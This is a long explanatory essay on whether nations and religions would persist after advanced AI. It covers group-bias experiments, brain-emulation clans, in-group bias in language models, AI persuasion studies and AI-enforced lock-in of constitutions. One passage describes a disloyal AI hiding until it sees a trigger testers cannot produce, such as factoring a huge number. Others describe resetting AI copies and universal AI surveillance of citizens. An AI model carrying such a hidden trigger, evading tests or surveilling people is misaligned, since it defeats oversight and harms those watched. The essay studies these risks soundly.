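When Papua New Guineans gave up their ancestral religions, they joined Catholic, Lutheran or Adventist congregations, and many kept their clans and languages. People might likewise lose today's nations and faiths after a singularity, but if they still had minds like ours, it seems very likely that they would soon divide into new groups. It is much harder to predict what altered humans, emulations or AI systems would do.

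### How little it takes to form a group

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel looked for the minimum conditions under which people favour their own group. He planned to start with meaningless groups and add one condition at a time until favouritism appeared, but it appeared with the meaningless groups alone. In his first experiment, 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed up on a screen. Tajfel told each boy privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, though he had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups. When one boy in a pair belonged to his own group and the other did not, most boys gave more to their own.

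In a second experiment, Tajfel split 48 boys into two groups by telling each boy that he preferred the paintings of Klee or of Kandinsky. The boys then awarded points worth money to members of both groups. In one set of choices, the options ranged from 7 points for a boy in their own group and 1 for a boy in the other, to 19 for their own and 25 for the other. The last option gave both boys the most, but many leaned towards the first, which earned their own side less money but kept it ahead.

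Muzafer Sherif had seen fiercer rivalry between groups in 1954, when he took 22 boys of about eleven, all strangers to one another, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. He kept them in two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles and spent the first week apart. When the staff set them against each other in a tournament with pocket knives as prizes, they burned flags and raided each other's cabins. Eating and watching films together didn't help. The boys made peace only after working together on problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that would not start. By the end, 36% of the friends the Rattlers chose were Eagles, up from 6%, and 23% of the friends the Eagles chose were Rattlers, up from 7.5%.

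Both studies have had serious critics. In 2018 the writer Gina Perry described an earlier attempt by Sherif, in 1953, in which the boys got to know one another before he split them into groups. His staff tried to provoke a fight, but the boys worked out what was going on and stayed friends, and Sherif abandoned the study. Tajfel's boys may have favoured their own group because they expected it to be generous in return. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in 1993 by paying people a fixed sum that nobody else's choices could affect, and the favouritism disappeared.

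Daniel Balliet and colleagues (2014) combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that, on average, people cooperated somewhat more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person facing a fellow member would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person facing an outsider about 59% of the time. The gap was larger in games where each player's reward depended on the other's choice, as Yamagishi would expect.

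So unaltered humans would probably go on forming groups. If a supposed taste in paintings can make schoolboys take sides, people without jobs will still find reasons to do the same. They might divide over which AI they trust or whether to change their own brains. But these experiments mostly measured favouritism, and loyalty also involves making sacrifices. Tajfel's boys were giving away a researcher's money, and nobody has shown that people will sacrifice much for a group they have just joined.

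Another worry is that abundance created by AI might remove one reason for rival groups to make peace. At Robbers Cave, the Rattlers and Eagles made peace because they needed one another to get water and food. In an automated camp, machines would have repaired the water supply for them. The boys would still have had a reason for rivalry, since prizes would be scarce and only one team can win a tournament.

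People might also be able to alter the tendency to favour their own group. Andreia Santos and colleagues (2010) studied 20 white children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people unusually unafraid of strangers. Unlike other children, they showed no preference for their own race when they matched good and bad traits to pictures, though they had the usual stereotypes about boys and girls. The study was very small, but it suggests that biology affects some group biases more than others, and that a change in the brain could weaken one of them. It is less clear whether anyone would want this change, since a country that removed its citizens' suspicion of foreigners would take a risk if its neighbours kept theirs.

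### Whether loyalties would fade on reflection

If group loyalties faded as people thought harder, removing them would not require operating on the brain. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would work out what everyone would wish under those conditions, act where those wishes agreed, and hold back where they conflicted.

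Yudkowsky proposed this as a goal for an AI and didn't promise that people's wishes would agree. He included all of humanity partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over whose values the AI received. The plan could settle disputes between nations only if some loyalties softened. If a Serb and an Albanian both still wanted Kosovo after a thousand years of reflection, the AI could not help either of them get it.

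There are good reasons to expect group loyalty to soften somewhat. Much hostility rests on false beliefs about outsiders, which a superintelligent adviser could correct. Contact with outsiders also seems to help. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) reviewed 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it, with a modest average correlation of about −0.21. But prejudice isn't the same as loyalty, and a Serb might lose all contempt for Albanians and still want Serbia to have Kosovo.

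Better reasoning can also make people better advocates for their own side. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented figures to interpret. When the figures were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually got the answer right. When the same figures were about gun control, they got it right mainly if the answer suited their party, and the most numerate people were the most divided along party lines. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success.

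Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill make the fullest case against convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They examine, one at a time, the reasons to expect that most people with power would come to share the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

People already agree on a lot, including the value of health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose and so appeal to people with quite different goals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. A group with its own galaxy would not face this kind of pressure.

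Moral progress so far may not show that people's values are converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies, and neither cause need continue once human labour has no economic value. Superintelligent advice might not do much to bring values together either, because people could ask for advice that takes their religion for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who already agree with them.

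Their last step covers both main views about what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on us, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same moral conclusions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison suggests that reflection could weaken agreement within present groups as well as prevent universal agreement. Suppose the average views of two religions are one unit apart, all their members begin at their own religion's average, and everyone then moves ten units in a random direction. Two members of the same religion will typically end up 14.1 units apart, and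 two members of different religions 14.2. People would still disagree, but knowing their religions would barely help predict who disagreed with whom.

Real people don't reflect in random directions. Catholics who consulted the same Catholic AI and talked mostly to one another would tend to change their views in similar ways. Groups might therefore survive if their members reflected together, but break up if each member reflected alone with a private adviser. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a shared nationality or religion is enough to bring people to the same final views, just as they doubt that shared humanity is.

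Loyalty may not depend on moral agreement. Most people love their parents without believing them to be the best people in the world, and learning more philosophy rarely changes this. A Dane could conclude that Danes matter no more than anyone else and still cheer for Denmark.

### Trade between groups that still disagree

Groups that still disagree may be able to bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine most people using the Milky Way for a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a small minority who want as much happiness as possible take all the other galaxies, so that each side gets nearly everything it wants. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals easily, and might write contracts that nobody could break.

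Bargaining is hardest between groups that care about the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. No act of worship can serve both gods, so either person could trade more easily with someone who mainly cares about the environment. Many of the worst quarrels between nations and religions are like this. Israelis and Palestinians can't each have sole control of the same hill in Jerusalem, and even owning a galaxy might not compensate either side for giving it up.

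Trade also brings the risk of threats. A group that learned what another group cared about most could threaten to destroy that thing unless the other group met its demands. If only a few people held power, most groups would have nothing to offer. The Parsis, for example, could hardly bargain for a place of their own if they owned no share of what was being divided.

### Clans of copies

Copying would change groups more directly than reflection would. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines a world in which brain emulations, or ems, do nearly all the work. An employer who finds an excellent lawyer can copy her a million times. Competition drives wages down to the cost of running an em, and only the most productive people get copied in large numbers. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than about a thousand humans.

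He calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clans to take over much of what families and other ties do now, because their members can predict and trust one another unusually well. A clan could lend its members money, guarantee their promises and warn them which jobs or marriages had gone badly for others just like them.

Most nations would hardly be represented among the ems. If the thousand originals were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one was Estonian would be only about 15%. But an Estonian who was chosen might have a billion copies, all of whom remembered growing up in Tartu. If the copies counted as citizens, they would outvote all other Estonians combined.

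Identical twins are the closest comparison we have for judging whether copies of one person would stay loyal to each other. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. But twins grow up expecting to be two people. Two copies who each remembered buying the same house and marrying the same woman would have strong reasons to quarrel over both.

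The economist Bryan Caplan objected instead that the humans who owned the first ems would choose to copy docile people, whose copies would live to serve their owners. Those ems would then be loyal to their owners and have little loyalty left for a clan.

Hanson's world also depends on emulation arriving before other AI can do the work more cheaply, which now looks unlikely. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is far from a working copy. If emulations come only after superintelligence, employers won't need them, and people may instead copy themselves out of love, vanity or fear of death. Clans might then be small, numerous and more like families.

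### Copies that would die for one another

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman extended the idea of loyal copies to superorganisms, by which he meant groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for a hive. He argued that economic competition would favour such groups. A firm that trained a better version of one of its workers would want to delete the old copies and run the new one on the computers they had used. Firms whose workers accepted this would improve faster than firms whose workers resisted.

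Very few people would agree to be deleted, but a firm would need only one. If one person in a million were willing, that would be about 8,000 people. The firm could test a volunteer in thousands of simulated situations, save a copy that had passed, and run new workers from that copy. It could return them to the saved state every evening to stop them from drifting away from the group's purpose.

A state could do the same with soldiers. A million copies of one thoroughly tested patriot would be much less likely to change sides than an ordinary army. Shulman argued that superorganisms might keep agreements that human governments can't, including agreements to limit an arms race, but that they might also override everyone else's values.

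A superorganism is vulnerable because its members share all their faults, so an argument, bribe or computer virus that worked on one would probably work on the rest. It is also unclear whether a worker who forgets everything each evening is loyal at all, or is just a tool that someone else keeps resetting. A patriot reset this way would love his country as sincerely as he did on the day he was scanned, but he could no longer learn that it had changed.

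### Group bias in language models

Today's AI systems learned from what people wrote, though they are not copies of anyone's brain. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models write sentences that began "We are" or "They are". They collected 2,000 sentences from each model and used a separate program to rate the tone. Of the 56 models that could continue the phrase directly, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". On average, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if "They are" sentences had a 50% chance of being positive, "We are" sentences would have a 66% chance.

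Human writing from the web had a milder form of the same bias, with figures of 68% and 70%, so the models had evidently learned it from people. When Hu and colleagues trained some of the models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, the figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. When they first removed the tweets that praised "us" or attacked "them", one small model ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less. Models that companies had adjusted to suit users' preferences also tended to be less biased.

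Chinese models have similar biases, according to *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026). Training them to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in tone, but had less effect on the gap in how often they were abusive.

None of this shows that a model is loyal to anything. The "we" in these sentences was nearly always a group of humans. For example, one model wrote that "we" were talented young people on their way to the next level, a group that did not include the model. A model can write such sentences without being loyal to the group, just as a novelist can write a convincing nationalist character without being a nationalist.

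Newer experiments put AI agents into groups of their own. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran a version of Tajfel's experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic set-up, eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Chen then had each agent make separate decisions and changed one thing at a time.

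When agents couldn't keep the points, as in Tajfel's experiment, a label alone was enough to produce strong favouritism. Among the twelve models that showed it, the two groups' shares typically differed by about 6 points out of 10. When agents could keep the points, the gap shrank to about 2. An agent's favouritism then depended mostly on what it had seen. If the record showed members of each group favouring their own, the agent did the same, even towards strangers who shared its label. Chen also wrote false records. When these showed a group treating everyone equally, the favouritism nearly vanished, and when they showed its members favouring the other group, it reversed. This happened with all fifteen OpenAI models.

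Three of the newest models instead divided the points evenly after the live rounds. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also split evenly. But Astra responded strongly to a false record in which the groups were hostile, so it is too early to conclude that better models stop taking sides.

The results are closer to conformity than to loyalty. An agent that favours the blue team because its teammates do will stop when they stop. But members of an established group did not leave on their own for a richer one, even when moving was free, which is harder to dismiss. Agents running on weaker models, though, often left if the richer group invited them. Chen's points bought nothing, so it is hard to say what agents gave up by handing them over. Wording also mattered a good deal, since putting the instructions into plain prose removed the effect of history on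 some of the smaller models.

Two other studies look at divisions that could matter outside a laboratory. Developers often combine models from several companies, and *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate less well when labels tell them which model family each one belongs to. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) examines the division between agents and people, and describes the bias as dependent on what the agents believe. If AI systems ever formed lasting groups, divisions by model family or between agents and people would be more natural than Blue and Gold. Copies of one model already share a name, a maker and nearly all their dispositions, so they have more in common than the boys in Tajfel's experiments did.

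### Whether competition would make AIs sociable

AI systems might also develop loyalties without copying ours, if they faced the pressures that produced human loyalty. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from a December 2025 talk, argues that human values are less arbitrary than people think. Cooperative creatures tend to outcompete others. Affection helps them cooperate, and anger and envy help them punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideals such as honour and justice. If many AIs compete and none dominates, they might arrive at something similar.

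Millidge, who works on AI, lists conditions for this. The AIs would need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, a memory of who had cheated, and a way to communicate. Cheating would have to be possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. Thinking would have to take enough effort that following a rule such as "don't steal" works better than reasoning through each case afresh. He is not sure AIs would meet these conditions. For example, they may be able to read one another's minds, which would make trust unnecessary.

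According to a long reply posted with the transcript, copying and merging undermine the comparison with humans. A person who wants help has to find other people and stay on good terms with them, but an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself, which already share its goals. It therefore has much less need for allies, and so for the feelings that keep allies together.

Two AIs with different aims could also merge. In the reply's example, a very large mind cares about paperclips and a small one, with 1% of the bargaining power, cares about staples. They could form one mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might be better off. If the small mind were a nation, its aims would survive in diluted form, but the nation would no longer exist.

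The reply also distinguishes friendship from behaviour that looks like it. Evolution made humans care about their friends for their own sake. A clever AI could act like a friend because it was useful, and would stop as soon as it wasn't. By that standard, an alliance of AIs might last for centuries without any member being loyal to it. Another commenter adds that even real affection among AIs need not extend to us. Companies have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead.

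The objection about copying seems stronger than the hope it answers, at least for AIs that can get more chips. If something such as a law or a shortage of computers kept them from copying themselves freely, they would be closer to our ancestors' situation and would have more use for allies. Even then, they might develop a recognisable form of loyalty that did not extend to existing nations or religions, such as Poland or Islam.

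### Whether AI could talk people out of their loyalties

AI may change human loyalties by talking to people, long before anyone can copy a brain. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had picked the topics and prepared for hours. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% were in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

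The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote nearly 300 words a message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Talking to an AI could also move people to act. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional fundraisers.

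But most of the effect wore off. When the researchers went back to the same people in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

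An opinion about policy is also much easier to change than a loyalty. People learn of many policies from the news and would lose no friends by changing their minds about them. Someone who leaves a strict religion may lose a marriage, a job and most of the people he knows. A typed conversation with a stranger doesn't make up for any of these losses, but an AI companion he had talked to daily for ten years might make up for some of them.

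The effect of a single conversation fades, so lasting influence would probably go to whoever talks to people most often. A government or church that supplied its members' everyday AI assistant could keep renewing their loyalty, and a foreign rival would have few chances to weaken it. This would tend to strengthen existing groups. If one company supplied the same assistant to everyone, it could weaken all groups or favour some over others.

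AI can also help bring groups closer together. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI read the opinions of small groups of British people and draft statements that all of them might accept. The participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But they were discussing public policy and had agreed to take part in a study, so their disagreements were much easier to resolve than the conflict in Kosovo.

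In 1994 a Rwandan radio station urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott later estimated that its broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the genocide, though some scholars doubt that radio mattered so much. Ten years after the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck played some communities a radio soap opera about reconciliation for a year, while others heard one about health. The reconciliation programme did little to change listeners' own beliefs, but it changed what they thought other Rwandans approved of, on matters such as marrying across group lines, and some of what they did. An AI that talked to everyone in a country every day could tell each person, truthfully or not, what their neighbours thought.

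## Whether groupings could be preserved indefinitely

An AI that talked to everyone in a country every day could help keep them loyal for as long as it ran and its purpose stayed the same. Rulers have tried to make their arrangements permanent without AI. In 1665 Frederick III of Denmark signed the King's Law, which gave him absolute power and required every later king to pass it on undiminished. The arrangement lasted more than 180 years. Only the king could enforce the law, and in March 1848, with crowds marching through Copenhagen, Frederick VII no longer wanted to. He gave up absolute power that month and signed a constitution a year later.

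In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could provide the enforcement such laws have lacked. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely this is than about whether it is possible, and accept that almost nobody might want to create an institution that its founders could never change.

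### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterward. They judge this by the predictions of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction would be a lock-in, and so would groups setting off for different parts of the galaxy if nobody could ever reunite them. The researchers are mainly concerned with global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

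Lock-in can permanently end a nation as well as preserve one, and it doesn't rule out all later change. If either the United States or China gained lasting dominance, the winner's government might later change beyond recognition, but the world would still have lost many of its possible futures. An outcome can also be locked in even when someone has the power to change it. For example, if a dictator could free his subjects but is certain never to do so, their subjection is permanent.

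### How an AI could guard a constitution

Will MacAskill describes the method for a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

1. The founders teach an AI what the constitution means and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
2. They give the AI the power to enforce it. The AI might run the country, or the country's automated soldiers and police might obey the constitution and consult the AI when its meaning is unclear.
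3. They store copies of the AI in many places.
4. They regularly start up the original AI and have it check the working systems, which may have changed as they learned.

MacAskill says the last step would be like Americans calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

No written text covers every question. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of embryo research, and they didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out the answer reliably. An AI could spend years asking a constitution's founders about unusual cases and remember all their answers. If brain emulation became possible, the founders could store their own minds. Finnveden and colleagues think these methods would preserve very different kinds of goals, including democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular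 religion.

Storing the result is probably the easiest part, because computers can correct their own errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of going wrong between one check and the next, independently of the others. If there are three copies and the majority decides, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With eleven copies, it is wrong about once in two billion. Error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less duplication. The copies also need to be far apart, so that a single disaster such as a meteorite strike doesn't destroy them all.

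Making an AI want to enforce the constitution is harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the founders would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because an institution without rivals could forbid better systems. The AI's values could also differ slightly from those of the founders, who might still prefer it to a long line of human successors. If the founders couldn't solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so ordinary politics would not continue.

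The AI also has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its values. The institution could reset its systems often and have less experienced copies supervise those that must remember more. Before an important decision, it could start several copies of the original, explain the situation to each in a different order and compare their answers. If a fresh copy strongly objected to a fair summary of an experienced copy's current goals, that would be a warning that the experienced copy's values might have changed.

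Tests would not catch everything. A disloyal system might wait to act until it received a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, so the testers would also need to understand its internal workings. If some argument persuaded every copy that encountered it, a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from that argument, and might even stop all research in philosophy.

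It would matter which moment in the founders' lives the AI preserved. In 1791 Madison told Congress that a national bank was unconstitutional. In 1816, as president, he signed a law creating a second national bank because he thought the country had accepted the first. A copy of Madison made in 1791 might have reported the 1816 law as a departure from the Constitution.

### Disasters and rebels

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. AI systems should be more likely to survive, because diseases don't affect them and they could run on nuclear power if dust from a huge eruption or asteroid impact blocked sunlight for years. But a nation needs people, so to preserve Denmark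 through such a disaster, machines would have to store food for the Danes as well as records of Danish laws and folk songs.

Unlike soldiers and officials, reliably loyal machines would not join a coup. The population could still rebel, but Finnveden and colleagues think that a separate AI could watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers that could probably do as many calculations as a human brain. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person, or $700 trillion for everyone, which is roughly six times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $880 a year for each person. Such close surveillance may be unnecessary, because the institution mainly has to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving its territory to found one.

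In about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot for plants and animals, and an institution would have to move into space to survive. It might meet aliens as powerful as itself, but probably not for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if there were no aliens. They are most confident that the goals could be stored and the institution defended, and less confident that the AI's values could be kept the same.

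### Rulers who never die and citizens who can't change their minds

People might also preserve a group by copying their own minds. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had instead copied his mind and put a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the police and army. Without foreign interference, such a regime might never have ended.

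Long life would help an ordinary dictator much less. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's calculation that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, presumably because so many lose power in other ways. Immortality would therefore mainly protect a regime that had already dealt with rebels and foreign enemies.

Parents and governments may also be able to choose what the next generation wants. Polish children under foreign rule could have become contented Russians or Germans, but parents who could design a child's preferences could ensure that the child stayed Polish or Catholic. A dictator who designed his subjects to admire him sincerely would have little need for police. MacAskill worries that designing people's preferences would also prevent moral progress. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because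 their opponents die, and the same may be true of moral ideas.

Adults could alter themselves too. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind, and a political extremist who makes his support for his party permanent to prove his loyalty. Other people might follow under social pressure. During a war, for example, citizens who refused to make their patriotism permanent could look like traitors.

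A person who made such a change would probably never undo it. Robin Hanson's *Old Folks See Culture Change* explains that we can repair damage to our memories or beliefs through further experience and thought, but if our deepest values change, we won't want to change them back.

A fixed loyalty could also have strange results if the group changed. In 1860 many leading Democrats defended slavery, and in 1964 a Democratic president signed the Civil Rights Act. Someone whose loyalty was fixed in 1860 would have had to support both positions if he was loyal to the party's name, or leave the party if he was loyal to its principles at the time.

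### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A government could make itself permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself very likely to last 10 years. During that time it finds a way to secure another 20 years, and during those it secures another 40. If this continues, the government secures years faster than they pass, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

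How long the government lasts depends on the probability that "very likely" stands for in each period. The table compares a risk of failure that stays at 5% with one that starts at 5% and halves each period.

| Period | Length in years | Total years | Chance of lasting if the risk stays at 5% | Chance of lasting if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 93% |
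| 3 | 40 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 655,360 | 1,310,710 | 42% | 90% |

If the risk stays at 5% per period, the government will almost certainly fall, though it may take millions of years. If the risk halves each period, the government has about a 90% chance of never falling. Even holding the risk at 5% is very demanding, because the periods keep getting longer. The yearly risk would have to fall from about one in 200, roughly what states faced between 1816 and 1945, to one in 13 million. No past government has come close to this. The Soviet government lasted 69 years without finding a way to make the next 69 safer, but MacAskill expects AI to provide one.

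He also suggests that the founders of the United States may already have done something like this. Some of their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years and become more influential. If the United States won the race to superintelligence, and AI then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future in a way they would have liked.

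The qualification "modified" matters because the Constitution of 1787 protected slavery and barred any amendment to end the import of slaves before 1808. Americans abolished slavery after a civil war and gave women the vote nationwide in 1920. If an AI had enforced the original text and allowed no amendments, the United States might still have slavery. The founders' more generous ideas survived partly because later Americans could change the Constitution. Finnveden and colleagues say that an AI could also protect the ability to make such changes, by blocking any change to a constitution that citizens had not voted for.

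### One preserved group or many

If a single authority dominated the world, it could preserve its own nation or creed and let the others disappear. It could also preserve the others by permanently guaranteeing their existence in a constitution enforced by AI. If the constitution guaranteed Denmark's borders and parliament, Danes would have no more reason to fear the authority in a million years than on the first day. They would need to get this guarantee before the authority became too strong to bargain with.

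Treaties could preserve several countries without an authority above them if the countries' own machines enforced the terms. In 1839 Prussia and four other great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, but Germany invaded in 1914 anyway. MacAskill proposes that countries could make every military and police machine on both sides obey their treaty. If the German army had consisted of such machines, it would not have crossed the border. Each side would have to inspect the other's AI systems well enough to confirm that they would obey the treaty, which nobody can yet do, and be sure that the other was not secretly making machines that would disobey it.

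A small country might also protect itself without anyone's agreement. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, advanced AI could let countries make threats they can't take back, such as a promise to use weapons of mass destruction against an attacker even if doing so hurts them too. Belgium could not have scared Germany much with such a threat in 1914, because a defeated government may prefer to surrender and save its people. A machine certain to retaliate would be more frightening, though an accident could set it off.

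MacAskill thinks that defence could become permanently easier than attack once people settle other star systems. Defensive advantages on Earth have never lasted. Castles protected their owners for centuries, until cannon could break the walls. But people may eventually have nothing important left to invent, and if defence is easier then, it will stay easier. Whoever then owned a star system could keep it for ever, sell it or give it away.

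The first division of the stars would therefore be extremely important, and it might happen soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. These could carry AI and tiny robots to build everything else on arrival. If each country received a share based on population, Estonia would get about 17 million of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. If stars went to whoever arrived first, it might get none. A division among states would leave out the Kurds, who have no state, and the Catholic Church would have to rely on the share for Vatican City's few hundred citizens or on countries with many Catholics.

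Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that one version of the lock-in argument makes the utopian assumption that most great powers will agree to set up a permanent institution. He adds that MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values mostly come from conquest, and that MacAskill neglects the practices and institutions that keep a culture diverse. In ancient China, for example, many schools of philosophy competed at a time when there were also many warring states. Schliesser is right that agreement is unlikely, but a conqueror could lock in values without it, and so could countries that nobody could invade. In the second case many groups would survive, though each might allow little internal disagreement.

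Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the long-term effects of AI, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his own argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says that technology could remove most of the usual causes of change, including ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited control over its territory, but that competition between societies might remain. A government with total control at home could still be attacked from outside, and that threat might force it to change.

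Karnofsky thinks this competition might end if the first country to automate research quickly became too strong for the others, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be easy to defend. Otherwise, he thinks the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive digital beings might take over most of the galaxy. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly asks whether natural selection would operate among immortal institutions that kept fighting one another. In a world like that, a nation that refused to change would be especially likely to disappear.

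### Whether a frozen nation would be the same nation

Nations have always changed, and preserving one exactly would stop that. If an AI had preserved the Polish nation of 1795, which consisted largely of nobles, it would have excluded the peasants whose descendants make up most of Poland today. The preserved nation would have had a good claim to be called Polish, but few Poles today would recognise it as their country.

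The Old Believers in Russia show how hard it is to keep a tradition unchanged. In the 1650s Patriarch Nikon changed several Orthodox rites, including how many fingers worshippers used to cross themselves. The Old Believers refused to follow him, but no bishop stayed with them for long, and without a bishop they could not ordain priests. Some accepted priests who had left the official church. Others did without priests and so gave up communion and most other sacraments, a far greater change than the ones they had rejected.

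An AI would preserve some parts of a nation more easily than others. It could keep a country's name, borders and membership rules the same with little judgment, because these can be written down precisely. It could enforce a language in schools and courts, though children would keep inventing slang. People's attachment to their nation would be much harder to preserve without altering the people themselves. Danes a thousand years from now might see their AI-protected customs as museum exhibits, or they might love them more because nothing else had lasted.

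A nation could also preserve its ability to change. The Danes could protect their territory and parliament for ever and leave everything else to future Danes. This would be closer to how nations have survived so far, though future Danes might then decide to end the nation, for example by joining Sweden. In February 2026 MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people should not try to lock in their best guesses about a good future, because those guesses may contain errors that they can't yet see.

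Values could also freeze without anyone intending it. AI models learn the norms of the time they are trained. If the models do not adapt and people ask them for advice every day, people's values may stop changing too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses mathematical models of populations that use AI frequently, and finds this danger particularly in forms of alignment that do not adapt. This evidence is only theoretical, and companies currently replace their AI systems within a year or two.

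Karnofsky points out that a society that keeps its options open can decide many times not to freeze itself, but if it ever does, it may have no second chance. If each generation had a 10% chance of choosing to freeze society, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 generations would do so.

### Whether the values would hold still

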